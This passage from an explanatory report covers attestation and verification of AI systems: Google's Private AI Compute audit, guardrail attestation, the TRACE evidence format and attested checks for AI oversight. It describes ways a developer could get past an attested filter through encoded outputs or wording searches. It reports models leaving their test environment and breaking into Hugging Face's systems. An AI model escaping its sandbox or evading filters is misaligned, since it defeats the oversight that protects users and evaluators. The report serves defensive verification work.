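- An identifier for each set of keys came from hashing three text fields joined by spaces. The fields "alice bob" and "charlie" would give the same hash as "alice" and "bob charlie".

The auditors thought the last gap had little practical effect. The first gap is more serious because a signature proves nothing if the checker doesn't know whose key made it. Google was still developing the procedure, and the auditors asked for a tool to automate it.

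The auditors judged overall that Google had robustly limited the risk, except that Google as a whole could still expose the data. They knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out. However, their example of how it could do so, a fraudulent token for a modified front end, involves only software. If phones required a public log entry for the front end, Google would have to either publish the modified program's measurement or fake that evidence as well. Google could still expose data, but doing so secretly would be harder.

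The auditors also think a court order is the most likely reason Google and one of its relay companies would work together to identify users. They expect that verifiable attestation of the running programs, which Google was planning, would make even that cooperation detectable.

An audit also covers only the versions the auditors saw. Most of the detailed work took place between June and September 2025, and Google updates its software frequently. If the auditors publish the hashes of what they reviewed, anyone can compare them with the log to see which later releases the auditors had not reviewed.

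### What Google has released since

In November 2025, Google promised to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both phone and server, allow more inspection of code and programs, and extend its bug bounty programme to Private AI Compute. On 23 September 2026 it published Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google has released an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to check that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data.

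This would bring Google much closer to Apple's design. The record's value depends on details that Help Net Security doesn't report, mainly whether it includes the programs or only their hashes, and whether phones will refuse to connect to a server that isn't in it.

The same announcement also describes a change that makes outside checks more important. Private AI Compute has so far erased everything when a task ends, but Google now plans to store a memory for each user, encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold. For each request, the phone will open an encrypted channel to a protected server, which will decrypt the memory it needs, answer, save any new context and encrypt the memory again. An attacker who compromised a server today would get the requests that passed through it. With stored memory, a single request could also expose what the assistant has learned about the user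 over months.

### Open designs

OpenPcc, the open-source system introduced earlier, lets anyone read its code. Publishing the code adds nothing to its single-digit overhead.

A company can change an open design before installing it, so clients still need a reproducible build and attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's general loader rarely changes, so outside reviewers would have much less code to reread than they would for a system with frequent releases.

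Openness requires a company to reveal some of how it runs its models. The weights can stay secret, because clients only need to know that the program around them doesn't store prompts or send them elsewhere. Apple's system mostly works this way already. Apple publishes the program images and some of the source code.

### Knowing the code and knowing the conduct

Even with complete source code, a reproducible build and a perfect log, the client knows only which instructions the server started with. The server's behavior also depends on its input, settings and undiscovered flaws. In the attack on NEAR AI, the malicious code ran inside approved software.

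A language model's behavior is harder to check than a server program's. An engineer can read a server program and find the line that writes a prompt to disk, but nobody can yet read billions of weights and predict how the model will answer. A hash of the weights can show that the model is the same one somebody tested last month, but the evidence that it is safe is only as good as that test.

A guardrail is a filter that checks an AI system's inputs or answers for dangerous content. Users normally have only the developer's word that it is switched on. Proof-of-guardrail, described in a 2026 paper, runs the filter on attested hardware, so users can verify that the promised filter was in use. But the developer can still defeat the filter.

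It is hard to stop a dishonest developer from getting around an attested filter, because the developer usually writes the rest of the system. If the filter blocks instructions for making a poison, for example, the developer could have the model write them in a private code that the filter doesn't recognise, then translate the answer after it has passed. The developer can also test thousands of wordings against a private copy of the filter until one gets through. In both cases the evidence is genuine, because the filter did run. Measuring and publishing the rest of the system would expose the translation step, although many developers would refuse to publish it. It wouldn't help against a wording that fools the filter.

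TRACE is an evidence format meant to record more directly what a system did. OPAQUE, which announced TRACE on 25 August 2026, developed it with companies including AMD and Intel and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. A TRACE record covers which software ran, which policies were in force, which classes of data were involved and which tools an AI agent used. The format combines existing standards, including the RATS architecture, SLSA and SPIFFE, so that a customer can read evidence from different cloud companies in the same way.

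The record can include only what passes through the software that writes it, so OPAQUE's chief executive overstates its reach in saying it will prove what AI systems "actually did". In an incident that OPAQUE itself cites, OpenAI's models left their test environment by an unexpected path and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A record of approved tool calls would not show actions taken on such a path. Investigators could still use it to see which restrictions were in force at the time, and a hardware signature would make it hard for the operator to rewrite that part afterwards.

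### Attested code for AI oversight

Regulators and outside evaluators also have trouble checking a model when the company won't show it to them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes that developers report their AI systems to at least one independent body during and after training. Developers would commit to every checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the training data between checkpoints, and the software around the model, without revealing any of them. A system would also need approval before deployment, even inside the company, and might have to pass a standard set of tests to get it.

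A simple way to commit to a secret file is to publish

C = H(r || file)

where r is a random number that the developer keeps. The body that holds C learns nothing useful about the file. If the developer later has to show the file and r to an inspector, the inspector recomputes C, and any other file would give a different value.

Attestation could link this commitment to the servers. A loader that hashes the weights, as described earlier, could compute C from the weights and r and include it in the server's evidence. An inspector could then check that the server is running an approved checkpoint without seeing the weights. The loader would have to be public, or at least open to the inspector, and the inspector would need evidence from the machine actually serving users. The relay and hardware attacks described earlier would work against an inspector as they do against a phone.

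When a model is tested, the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the questions, because the next model could be trained on them, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite behind a cryptographic barrier meant to protect both.

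An attested machine suits this kind of test. The developer and the evaluator inspect a small test program and agree on its measurement. Each then releases its decryption key only to a machine that reports this measurement, and the program outputs only the score. Both parties have to check what counts as a score, because a program that returned full answers could reveal the questions.

A test like this shows how the model behaved on those questions. The approval scheme also lets an inspector check that a server is running the model that passed, but only if the inspector knows the server exists. A company could attest every machine on its official list and still run an unapproved model on undeclared computers. Finding those computers would require other evidence, such as chip sales records or electricity use.
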